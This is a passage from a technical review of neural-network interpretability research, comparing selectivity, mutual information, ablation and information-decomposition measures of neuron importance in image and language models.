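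They tested a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons on handwritten digits, and two convolutional networks, one with 11 layers on CIFAR-10 and one with 50 layers on ImageNet. They set neurons or feature maps to zero one at a time and measured how much the loss (the penalty for wrong or unsure predictions) rose on test images.

In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective neurons had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, removing selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Mutual information was also generally a poor predictor of damage, although it was somewhat related to damage in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

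These experiments were part of a larger argument about why some networks do well on new data. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images withstood cumulative ablation better than the five that did worst. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels were even more fragile. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, made networks more robust to ablation and their feature maps less selective. Morcos and colleagues therefore suggested that highly selective neurons may even be harmful.

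The ablation results show only that a trained network can usually do without one selective neuron. Removing neurons one at a time doesn't reveal the importance of a neuron when another duplicates it, so the network could still depend heavily on selective neurons as a group.

### Losses that overall accuracy hides

Zhou and colleagues replied the same year that measuring damage over all classes together misses most of what a selective neuron does. For example, removing their filter for beds greatly reduces accuracy on youth hostels but hardly affects overall accuracy. They repeated the test for every filter in several layers of the same network, which used an older design called AlexNet and had 365 classes.

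Removing a single filter never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. But for more than half of the filters in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest loss was 50 points on waterfalls, after removing a filter that responds to them. Removing that filter also lowered accuracy on fountains and hot springs.

The largest of 365 changes may look impressive no matter what one removes, so these figures need a comparison. When Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of filters instead of single filters, the worst-hit class lost less accuracy. For each class, they also picked the filters whose removal lowered its accuracy most. Removing five of these lowered accuracy on the class by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random filters made almost no difference.

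The same experiments confirm the original finding that selective filters do less damage to overall accuracy. They also show that selective filters do more damage to the class they hurt most. An invented example with ten equally frequent classes shows how both can be true:

| Neuron removed | Loss on the worst-hit class | Loss on each other class | Loss of overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 30 points | 0 points | 3 points |
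| General | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points |

The general neuron matters more for overall accuracy, and the selective neuron matters far more for one class.

It is less clear how well selectivity predicts these concentrated losses. Zhou and colleagues call the relation particularly strong, but Barrett and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original study, put the correlation at about 0.22 in magnitude, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Some highly selective neurons were critical for a class, but many others were unimportant.

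Selectivity is more useful for predicting which class a filter's removal will hurt most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make this prediction from the filter's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. They fitted it on three copies of AlexNet and tested it on two others, where it picked the right class for 38% of filters, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

The sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights predicted the amount of damage better. It was related to both overall loss and the loss on the worst-hit class. Morcos and colleagues had found that this sum was unrelated to selectivity in their ImageNet network and negatively related to it in their CIFAR-10 network, which fits with selectivity being a poor guide to overall damage.

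### Ranking neurons within a layer

Amjad and colleagues kept overall accuracy as the outcome but changed which neurons they compared. They used fully connected networks of three kinds:

| Images | Neurons in each hidden layer | Networks trained per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100, 100 | 50 |
| Clothing | 100, 100 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250, 500, 250, 500 | 35 |

The networks used ReLU or sigmoid nonlinearities. Some were trained with no safeguard against overfitting, and others with a penalty on large weights, dropout, or dropout with batch normalisation. The researchers scored the neurons on one set of images, removed them cumulatively in ranked order by setting them to zero, and measured accuracy on another set.

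They first ranked all the neurons in a network together by mutual information. In the ReLU networks trained on digits, removing the least informative neurons first did more damage than removing neurons at random, the opposite of what we would expect if mutual information were a good guide to importance. The difference was small in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and large in networks trained with dropout.

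Neurons in later layers tend to have higher scores. In the digit networks trained with dropout, most neurons in the first hidden layer carry less information about the label than any neuron in the second. Removing the lowest-ranked neurons first therefore removes almost all of the first layer before any of the second. First-layer neurons detect general features that the second layer combines into evidence for particular digits, so the second layer can't work without them.

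When Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons within each layer, the result changed. In ReLU networks without batch normalisation, removing neurons with high mutual information or KL selectivity generally did more damage than removing random ones, and removing those with low mutual information did less. In the clothing networks, for example, removing the 50 neurons with the lowest mutual information from the second hidden layer had a negligible effect. But removing neurons with low KL selectivity from that layer did more damage than removing random ones. Some of these low-selectivity neurons may separate groups of classes, as neuron B does.

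Information scores agree with ablation partly because both separate active neurons from silent ones, which is easy to do. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, only about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, while removing all the others had almost no effect. A silent ReLU neuron always outputs zero, so its information score is zero and setting it to zero changes nothing. Any score that separates silent neurons from active ones would pass this test, even if it ranked the active ones badly.

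Many active neurons in the fourth layer overlap. The 100 neurons with the highest scores were enough for full accuracy, but the researchers had to remove about 250 of the highest-scoring ones to stop the network from classifying. A neuron in the top 100 can therefore be very informative and still easy to replace.

### Simpson's paradox

A relation that holds within every group can disappear or reverse when the groups are combined. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and Amjad and colleagues use it to reconcile their results with those of Morcos and colleagues. Here are six invented neurons in two layers:

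| Layer | Information about the label (bits) | Accuracy lost on removal (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 3 |

Within each layer, ablating a more informative neuron always lowers performance more, and the correlation is 1. Across all six neurons, however, the Pearson correlation is −0.79 and the rank correlation is −0.54, because the difference between the layers outweighs the pattern within them. Neurons in layer 1 average 0.2 bits, and ablating one lowers performance by 8 points on average, compared with 0.8 bits and 2 points in layer 2.

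Both conditions for the paradox occur in real networks. Morcos and colleagues also found that selectivity rises with depth in their convolutional networks, and that removing units from early layers does more damage in all three of their networks. Amjad and colleagues conclude that one shouldn't compare information scores across layers. Anyone who prunes with these scores should choose how many neurons to remove from each layer rather than remove the lowest-scoring neurons in the whole network.

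But the paradox explains a negative pooled correlation only if the correlations within the layers are positive. Morcos and colleagues had already separated the layers of their two convolutional networks and found no positive relation between selectivity and importance. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relation. Morcos and colleagues didn't separate the layers of their digit network, which is the one most like the networks of Amjad and colleagues, so the paradox may well explain the weak correlation there.

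### Why the results within layers differ

The two studies differ in several other ways, including the type of network, batch normalisation, and whether the researchers removed neurons one at a time or cumulatively. A later experiment helps to separate the effects of these differences. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, removed feature maps cumulatively from each of the four modules (groups of neighbouring layers) separately, in ten copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet.

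| | Morcos and colleagues | Amjad and colleagues | Ranadive and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Convolutional, 11 and 50 layers | Fully connected, 2 or 4 hidden layers | Convolutional, 50 layers |
| Batch normalisation | Yes | No, in the networks with clear results | Yes |
| Score | Selectivity index, mutual information | Mutual information, KL selectivity | Selectivity index |
| Removal | One at a time | Cumulative | Cumulative |
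| Do high-scoring neurons matter more than others in the same part of the network? | Less in early layers, no difference in later ones (selectivity index) | Mostly yes | Less in the first three modules, more in the last |

In the first three modules, removing the most selective feature maps first did less damage than removing feature maps in random order. The negative relation in early layers therefore isn't just a side effect of removing units one at a time.

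Each module contains several layers, so Simpson's paradox could occur within a module. This is unlikely to explain the result for the first module, where selectivity falls with depth. If earlier layers also matter more in that module, analyzing its layers together should make the selective feature maps look more important, but they looked less important.

The evidence for batch normalisation is more direct, because Amjad and colleagues trained the same fully connected networks with dropout alone and with dropout plus batch normalisation. The scores predicted damage in the networks with dropout alone, but the results were inconclusive when batch normalisation was added. With batch normalisation, more neurons in the deeper layers were active and individually informative, which may mean that they duplicated each other more. Batch normalisation can't be the whole explanation, though, because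 ResNet-50 uses it throughout, and selective feature maps still mattered more than random ones in its last module.

The version of AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues used for their main results has no batch normalisation, and removing its selective filters still reduced overall accuracy less than removing less selective ones. However, they combined the filters from all layers in that comparison, so differences between layers may explain the result.

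Distance from the output may also matter. A network with two hidden layers has no layer far from its output, so its neurons may be more like those in the last module of ResNet-50 than those in the first. Class-specific signals are directly useful near the output, whereas an early layer has to supply general features for many later computations. The sigmoid networks of Amjad and colleagues do not fit this explanation, because they were equally shallow and the scores were still only very weakly related to the damage from ablation.

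### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a network loses a neuron that it learned to work with. It doesn't show whether the network needed to learn a selective neuron in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

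The researchers averaged the selectivity index over the feature maps in each layer and then over all layers except the output layer. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. With α at −1, for example, a network with an average selectivity index of 0.35 receives a penalty of 0.35. The researchers trained 20 networks with different random seeds for each value of α.

They trained an 18-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Setting α to −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Reducing selectivity below about 0.10 increasingly harmed accuracy.

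In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they cut selectivity 2.5-fold with no loss of accuracy, and about 20-fold with a loss of only 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy on both datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, even the smallest reward they tried reduced accuracy, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%.

The penalty might cause a network to spread a class-specific signal over several neurons, so that no single neuron is selective but a weighted sum of them is. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the most selective combinations of activations. The maximum selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, so selectivity hadn't simply shifted from single neurons to combinations of them. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum barely changed, which suggests that class-specific combinations remain close to the output even when individual neurons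 are not selective.

The experiment provides good evidence that these networks can work without much of the selectivity they normally learn. But training with the penalty produces a different network, so an ordinary network may still rely on its selective neurons.

A neuron can also be informative despite low selectivity. The earlier neuron with activations of 4.9 for cats and 5.1 for dogs separates the two perfectly, but its selectivity index is only 0.02. The neurons in a network with low selectivity could therefore still be individually informative, so the result is stronger evidence against the need for class detectors than against mutual information as a score.

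### Selectivity early in training

If networks can work with so little selectivity, it is unclear why they learn it. To find out, Ranadive and colleagues tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 during training. It rose sharply in every module during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). Over the next few epochs, it fell in the first three modules but stayed high in the last.

In the first and third modules, removing selective feature maps also did more damage early in training than later. The effect was less clear in the second. But even in the early epochs, removing random feature maps from these modules did more damage than removing selective ones. The ablations show that selective neurons become less important during training, but not that they were ever the most important.

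The researchers then applied the selectivity penalty to the first three modules at a strength of α = −20, starting at different times. Networks penalised from the beginning did much worse than normal ones, but those penalised from the second or sixth epoch onwards did almost as well as normal ones. Selectivity therefore seems to matter most in the first epoch.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective neurons offer a crude shortcut at the start of training. Early and late modules represent images in similar ways at that stage, so later layers may be able to pass on class signals from earlier ones with little further processing. The shortcut becomes unnecessary as the network learns better features, and the selective neurons that remain in early layers are left over from this phase.

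The network can recover from early suppression. When the researchers removed the penalty after four epochs, the network had caught up by about epoch 20, but when they kept it on from the start, the network still hadn't recovered after 60 epochs. A penalty this strong might also disrupt early training for reasons other than the loss of useful class detectors. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs also did harm. A much weaker penalty, at α = −1, made little difference whenever it started.

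### Tests in transformers

In language models, the effect of removing one neuron is often too small to rank reliably, as Mishra found, so most tests remove a group. Researchers remove the highest-scoring neurons together and compare the damage with that from removing a random group of the same size. This can show that the top of a ranking is better than chance, but not that the rest of the order is right or that low-scoring neurons are unimportant.

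*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applies this test to neurons that respond differently to the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "match" or "light". In models with up to 345 million parameters, replacing the activations of about 50 of these neurons with their averages changed predictions three to five times as much as doing the same to matched groups of other neurons. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1. The absolute changes were small in all the models.

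The damage was also specific. In GPT-2, removing the neurons for one sense of a word raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. This test resembles Zhou and colleagues' measurement of class-specific losses, since both measure damage where the neuron is selective. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* also reports domain-specific damage. It was most specific for language neurons, whose removal lowered performance by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% elsewhere.

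*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) adapts LAPE, the entropy score for language neurons, to find neurons in an audio model that respond to particular classes of sound. In one test, setting 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz to zero affected genre classification more than setting random neurons to zero did.

A neuron's average score can be much less useful than the difference in its score between two kinds of input. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) compares three ways of selecting 28 neurons, about 0.006% of a language model's total. Switching off the 28 whose impact score differed most between random text and examples from HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, lowered performance by 17.8%. Switching off the 28 with the highest average impact, or 28 random ones, had a negligible effect. Neurons with a high average may be active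 on almost everything, as entropy's ranking of neuron C suggests.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* goes further than comparing the top group with a random one, by loosening its cut-off to include neurons whose activations are less distinctive of a language. As the cut-off loosened, the damage from ablation became steadily less specific to the target languages in both models tested. This gradual change is better evidence that the score ranks neurons sensibly, although it still comes from ablating groups rather than single neurons.

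Other transformer studies find that activations and effects diverge. In the vision transformer ViT-B, activations carry more information about the class in deeper layers. But *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) finds that the most active features in the late layers increasingly inhibit the output. These features come from an autoencoder, but the same problem applies to neurons. If a neuron's activation reliably indicates a class but the neuron suppresses the network's output for that class, it has high mutual information with the class, yet removing it can make the network better at recognising that class.

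*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) chooses language neurons in 17 language models by two scores, how strongly a neuron fires for a language and gradient times activation. The rankings diverge because a neuron can be very active on Chinese text without affecting how well the model predicts that text. Removing the Chinese neurons chosen by gradient times activation hurt performance on Chinese more than on English in all 17 models. But the two scores give different results for which language shows a clear effect and in which direction. The only finding that holds for both is that most models have some neurons specific to a language.

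In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison. They gave five language models a website's domain name and IP address and asked them to copy one of the two. They first found the attention heads that mattered for this task, then ranked the coordinates of those heads' outputs in two ways. (They call these coordinates neurons, but they are not MLP activations.) One ranking used the drop in the correct answer's log-probability when a coordinate was set to zero. The other used the mutual information between the coordinate's activation, sorted into eight bins, and a label for whether the prompt was a retrieval question or an ordinary one.

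| Model | Top coordinate in the two rankings | How well the top coordinate by ablation detects retrieval questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Same coordinate | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same head, different coordinate | 0.665 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Different heads | 1.000 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Same head, different coordinate | 1.000 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Same head, different coordinate | 0.969 |

The last column gives the probability that a simple detector using only that coordinate scores a random retrieval prompt above a random prompt of another kind, so 0.5 is chance. The two rankings had the same top coordinate in only one of the five models. But in four, the coordinate that ablation ranked first was also an almost perfect detector. The top coordinates may therefore differ because several coordinates carry nearly the same information, which is how Kadir and colleagues interpret the result. A correlation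 over all the coordinates would be more informative than a comparison of the top ones.

The disagreement between the two scores is clearer in Qwen3-8B. Its top coordinate by ablation detected retrieval questions no better than random coordinates did, although a detector using the whole head was perfect. The two scores also measure different things in this experiment, since a coordinate can indicate that the prompt is a request for an IP address without helping the model copy the right one.

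The detectors based on single coordinates also generalized poorly to new data. When Kadir and colleagues tested them on internet records from another source, with trivia questions as the other kind of prompt, three of the five did worse than chance. The one for Qwen3.5-9B fell from 1.000 to 0.285, while the detectors using whole heads stayed at 0.971 or above.

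## Measuring information that neurons share or carry only jointly

Even a perfectly estimated score for a single neuron can mislead, because the neuron's value to the network depends on what information the other neurons carry. Amjad and colleagues describe two cases in which mutual information is misleading for this reason. For a numerical example of each, suppose there are two equally frequent classes, so the label holds 1 bit of information, and every neuron is either active or silent.

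In the first case, two neurons always have the same activation. Both are active on every image of one class and silent on every image of the other. Each carries 1 bit about the label, the highest possible score, although the network needs only one of them.

In the second case, the label is the exclusive-or of the two neurons. An image belongs to the first class if exactly one neuron is active, and to the second if both are active or both are inactive. Each neuron is active on half of the images in each class, so it scores 0 bits on its own, even though the two neurons together determine the label.

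Single ablation makes the opposite mistake with the first pair and no mistake with the second. Suppose the next layer can read the label from either of the identical neurons, or has to compute the exclusive-or of the other two:

| | Information, each neuron | Information, both together | Accuracy lost, one set to zero | Accuracy lost, both set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical pair | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 points | 50 points |
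| Exclusive-or pair | 0 bits | 1 bit | 50 points | 50 points |

Mutual information therefore ranks the identical neurons above the exclusive-or neurons, while ablating single neurons gives the opposite ranking, even though both measurements are correct. Some of the disagreement between information scores and ablation in real networks may arise for the same reason.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

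Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, separates these cases. It divides the information that two neurons, T₁ and T₂, carry about a label Y into four parts, none of which can be negative:

- R, the redundant information, is available from either neuron alone.
- U₁ is available only from the first neuron.
- U₂ is available only from the second neuron.
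- S, the synergistic information, is available only from both neurons together.

Ordinary mutual information puts three constraints on these parts:

I(T₁, T₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(T₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(T₂; Y) = R + U₂

For the identical pair, all three quantities on the left are 1 bit. Subtracting the third equation from the first gives U₁ + S = 0, so U₁ and S are both 0. The second equation then gives 1 bit of redundancy, R. For the exclusive-or pair, the second and third equations give R + U₁ = 0 and R + U₂ = 0, so R, U₁ and U₂ are all 0. The first equation then gives 1 bit of synergy, S.

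Most pairs are harder, because three equations can't fix four unknowns. Somebody has to add a rule for one of the parts. A common choice is the minimum rule, which sets redundancy to the smaller of the two neurons' scores:

R = min(I(T₁; Y), I(T₂; Y))

Synergy is then the information in the pair minus the larger of the two scores.

*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) studies the written reasoning steps of language models using a different rule, from 2014 work by Nils Bertschinger and others. This rule defines unique information first. U₁ is the least information about the target that the first source adds to the second, across all joint distributions that preserve each source's own relation to the target.

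The two rules can give completely different answers. Take four equally frequent classes, A, B, C and D. The first neuron is active on A and B, and the second is active on A and C. Each carries 1 bit, and together they carry 2 bits, which identify the class. The minimum rule reports 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information. Under Bertschinger's rule, each neuron has 1 bit of unique information, and there is no redundancy or synergy. (The class fully determines both activations here, so there is only one joint distribution to consider.)

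For pruning, the second answer is more useful, since neither neuron can replace the other. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, acknowledge that the minimum rule can find redundancy between uncorrelated sources. They consider the rule standard for variables with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution but not necessarily suitable for others. Nobody has found a rule that satisfies everyone, and *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) explains that some desired properties of a redundancy measure contradict one another.

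### Shortcuts for many neurons

With more than two neurons, some parts are combinations, such as information that neuron 1 carries by itself and that neurons 2 and 3 carry only jointly. The number of parts grows from 4 for two neurons to 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and 7,828,352 for six. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables, which rules it out for even a small hidden layer.

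Estimation is also harder, because a pair of neurons has more possible outcomes than one neuron, which increases the plug-in estimate's upward bias. Suppose two one-bit neurons carry no information about ten classes, and the researcher has 100 images. The estimate will be about 0.2 bits for the pair but less than 0.1 for either neuron, so the minimum rule will give about 0.1 bits of synergy that doesn't exist.

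*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) recorded which tokens each attention head attended to most on 500 maths problems. In the first layer of BERT, an early language model, nearly every pair of heads had a mutual information of about 6.215 nats, which Bouchaffra interprets as high redundancy. But 6.215 is also the natural logarithm of 500, the highest value that 500 samples can give. Two unrelated heads would reach it if each produced a different record on every problem, so the figure is probably an artefact of the sample size.

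The simplest way to avoid the full decomposition is to decompose every pair of neurons and average the results for each neuron. Another is to draw small subsets, such as triplets, decompose those fully and combine the results. Pairwise decomposition misses information that three or more neurons carry only jointly. For example, if the label depends on whether the number of active neurons among three is odd or even, no pair carries any information about the label, but all three together determine it.

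A third option is to compute a single number for the whole group. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, introduced the O-information for this purpose. For n variables X₁ to Xₙ, it is

Ω = (n − 2) H(all) + Σ [H(Xⱼ) − H(all except Xⱼ)]

where H is entropy and the sum runs over all n variables. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy does. It is always 0 for two variables, so a researcher who wants to include the label needs at least two neurons.

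In the identical pair, the two neurons and the label are three copies of one bit. The entropy is 1 bit for all three together, for any two and for each one alone, so Ω is 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1. In the exclusive-or pair, any two of the variables determine the third. The entropy is 2 bits for all three together and for any two, and 1 bit for each one alone, so Ω is 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1.

For two neurons and a label, Ω equals R − S whichever rule defines redundancy. This avoids the dispute over rules but loses information. In the example with four classes, Ω is 0, which could mean 1 bit each of redundancy and synergy, or none of either. *Heterophily as a generative mechanism for self-organized synergistic interdependencies* (2026) gives the same warning about values near 0.

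The O-information also treats the label like any other variable. Three identical neurons that carry no information about the label still give a value of +1 when the label is included, because they duplicate one another. A positive value therefore doesn't show that the neurons share information about the label.

### Redundancy and synergy in small image networks

Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, used the O-information to look for important groups of neurons. They trained 20 networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons. In every layer, they looked for the most synergistic group of neurons, which had the lowest O-information when taken together with the label, and the most redundant group, which had the highest. They checked all 38,760 groups of six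 neurons in each layer, and built larger groups by adding one neuron at a time to the best group so far.

Redundancy dominated in the first layer, and synergy dominated in the last. Clauw and colleagues suggest that the first layer detects general features, such as edges, that many classes share, and that the last layer specialises in classification.

This is almost the reverse of what Amjad and colleagues inferred from their ablations. In the first hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, each neuron's activation varied a lot but revealed little about the class, and removing neurons in ranked order did about as much damage as removing them at random. They took this as a sign of synergy. In the second layer of their digit networks, individual neurons were very informative but the ranking again made little difference, which they took as a sign of redundancy. They therefore suggest giving more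 weight to synergistic information in early layers and to unique information in deep ones.

Clauw and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the limits of scores for single neurons, but their measurement also has limits. Correlated neurons in the first layer would raise the O-information even if the information they share is unrelated to the digit. Clauw and colleagues also used layers a fifth as wide as the digit layers in the other study, so fewer neurons near the output could be duplicates.

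To avoid sorting activations into bins, they estimated entropy by transforming each variable to have a Gaussian distribution and using the formula for the joint entropy of Gaussian variables. That formula depends only on the correlations between pairs of variables. In an exclusive-or relation, the standard example of synergy, these correlations are all 0, so the method would give 0 instead of −1. It can detect other kinds of synergy, such as a target that is the sum of two independent inputs.

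To test whether the synergistic groups matter, they reset the networks to their initial weights and retrained only the neurons in the most synergistic group of each layer, with the others frozen. They avoided ordinary ablation because removing neurons puts a network in a state that never occurred in training. The synergistic groups lost less accuracy than random ones, while neurons chosen by their individual mutual information did about as well as random ones. This is good evidence that choosing neurons as a group helps in finding a small network that can learn the task. It is weaker evidence about what the original network relied on, because the retrained neurons can take on new roles.

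### Synergy in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied pairwise decomposition to much larger networks. Their units are not neurons. In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, they are attention heads. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they are experts, the separate feed-forward networks among which such a model chooses for each token. The method has five steps:

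1. Give the model 60 prompts, which range from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue, and let it generate 100 tokens in response to each.
2. At every token, record the norm (the length) of each unit's output vector. This turns each unit into a series of 100 numbers per prompt.
3. For every pair of units, decompose the information that their two norms at one token carry about their two norms at the next.
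4. Average the results over tokens and prompts, and then over all the pairs that include a given unit.
5. Rank the units by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract the second rank from the first to get the synergy-redundancy rank.

The decomposition in step 3 has 16 parts, because each of the four kinds of information at one token can become any of the four kinds at the next. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use two of these parts. They define synergy as information that is available only from both norms together at both tokens, and redundancy as information that is available from either norm alone at both tokens.

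In a model with 100 heads, a head that ranks, counting from the bottom, 90th for synergy and 20th for redundancy gets a score of 70. A head near the top or the bottom of both rankings gets a score near 0.

The calculation uses no labels, so synergy between two heads means that their norms jointly predict their own next values, not that the heads jointly determine the right answer, as the exclusive-or neurons do. The norm also discards the direction of a head's output. If a head writes one vector for "true" and an equally long vector in the opposite direction for "false", its norm never changes, so the head carries no information by this measure. The researchers accept that the norm is a simplification.

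In all the model families, the middle layers were the most synergistic, and the early and late layers were mostly redundant. The team calls the middle layers a synergistic core, after a similar pattern found earlier in the human brain. In Pythia-1B, whose developers published copies from throughout its training, the pattern was absent at the start and gradually emerged. The pattern therefore isn't simply a product of the architecture, or of an estimation error that would affect any network with that architecture.

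Three experiments tested whether the synergistic units matter:

- The researchers removed units one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the intact and damaged models. Both models received the text that the intact one had written, so early differences couldn't accumulate. In all four models they tested, this order changed the predictions more than the average of five random orders.
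- They added random noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic units and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell much more than when they added noise to random units, and adding it to the most redundant units did the least damage.
- They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further while updating only half of its attention heads. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, updating the most synergistic half gave higher accuracy on MATH than updating a random half or the most redundant half. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice made no significant difference.

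In the reinforcement learning experiment, which had five runs per condition, the advantage was about 1.4 standard deviations over the random half and 5.0 over the redundant half. These figures are large partly because they are the gap divided by the variation between runs, which can be small even when the gain in accuracy is modest. The team suggests that supervised training lets a model memorise solutions anywhere in the network, while reinforcement learning depends on the parts that combine information.

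### Whether depth explains the damage

All three experiments compare units at different depths. The most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, the most redundant ones are mostly near the two ends, and the random heads come from all layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues matched the random sets by number of parameters, but they don't describe matching them by layer. The results could therefore mean that middle layers matter more for these tasks, with synergy as a by-product of depth.

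Damage to the middle layers is also more concentrated than random damage. Removing a quarter of all heads at random leaves about three quarters of the heads in every layer, and these may compensate for the loss. Removing the same number from the middle layers could leave several neighbouring layers with almost no heads.

Several earlier studies found that language models can lose middle layers with little harm, which could mean that depth works against the result. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply that those studies used tasks that need little integration of information. If they are right, middle layers are especially important for tasks like MATH, so it is more important to separate the effect of synergy from that of depth.

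Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, provide a partial check. They used the same pairwise method on ten school maths problems and found that the most synergistic heads were away from the outermost layers in Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. They then removed heads from Gemma 3 in three different orders, leaving the first and last layers intact. Accuracy fell most when they removed synergistic heads first, less when they removed heads in random order, and least when they removed redundant heads first.

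Leaving out two layers shows that the result doesn't depend on the first or last layer. But the random heads still came from a wider range of depths than the synergistic ones. The same study also skipped whole layers, without selecting heads for synergy, and found that skipping a middle layer generally disturbed later layers more than skipping an outer one. We would expect this if depth explained much of the damage.

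A better control would remove a random head from the same layer in place of each synergistic head. If removing the synergistic heads still did more damage, depth could not be the reason. Amjad and colleagues faced the same problem with mutual information, and their results changed when they ranked neurons within each layer. The fine-tuning experiment needs the same control, because middle layers might respond better to reinforcement learning.

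The location of the synergy may also depend on the type of unit. When Zhang, Shen and colleagues analysed the output of each layer's MLP without attention, synergy rose gradually from the early layers towards the later middle ones, and the peak in the middle was less pronounced. However, they reduced each MLP's whole output to one number per token, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did not analyse the MLPs in models without experts. Neither study therefore shows which individual neurons are synergistic, or whether synergistic neurons matter more than others.

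### What pairwise synergy establishes

Riedl and Rosas later set out what evidence a claim about synergy needs. They distinguish five levels: detecting synergy, locating it, showing that it has a causal role, controlling it, and predicting new results from it. From the study of the synergistic core, which Rosas helped write, they count the pairwise ranks as detection, the concentration in middle layers as location, the ablations as causal evidence, and the reinforcement learning result as control.

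Pairwise scores don't measure synergy among three or more heads, so a head with a low score may still be essential to a larger group. Zhang, Shen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Riedl and Rosas also recommend comparing every estimate with a null model, which shows how much synergy the method would measure if there were none. For a series of activations, this means cutting the series into blocks and shuffling them, which preserves most of the similarity between neighbouring tokens but breaks the relation between the heads. Without this comparison, a head could rank as synergistic because its norm changes smoothly from token to token, or because 100 tokens are too few for a precise estimate. They also advise repeating the analysis with a different redundancy rule, time step and choice of unit. The study of the synergistic core did the last of these checks and found the same pattern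 in heads and in experts.

The missing control for depth matters most at the causal level, where it leaves open whether the heads are important because they are synergistic.

Riedl and Rosas also warn that synergy in a network's activity doesn't prove that the network combines the units in its computation. Comparing the effects of removing units together and one at a time would test this more directly. That comparison distinguished the redundant pair of neurons from the cooperating pair.

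## Predicting important neurons from descriptions of classes

All the methods so far start by running a network on examples. In *Choose Your Neuron*, Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018) instead tried to predict, from a description alone, which neurons would matter for a class the network had never seen. They then built a classifier from the prediction, a method they called Neuron Importance-Aware Weight Transfer (NIWT). Newer methods recognise unseen classes far better, but NIWT is a useful test of whether importance scores correspond to things people can describe.

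In zero-shot learning, a network trains on photographs of some classes (the seen classes) and then has to recognise others (the unseen classes) from descriptions. Suppose a network can recognise many birds but not the red-bellied woodpecker, which has a white breast, a red crown and spotted wings. If some filters already respond to white breasts and red crowns, a new classifier could combine them, but the network hasn't learned which filters correspond to those words.

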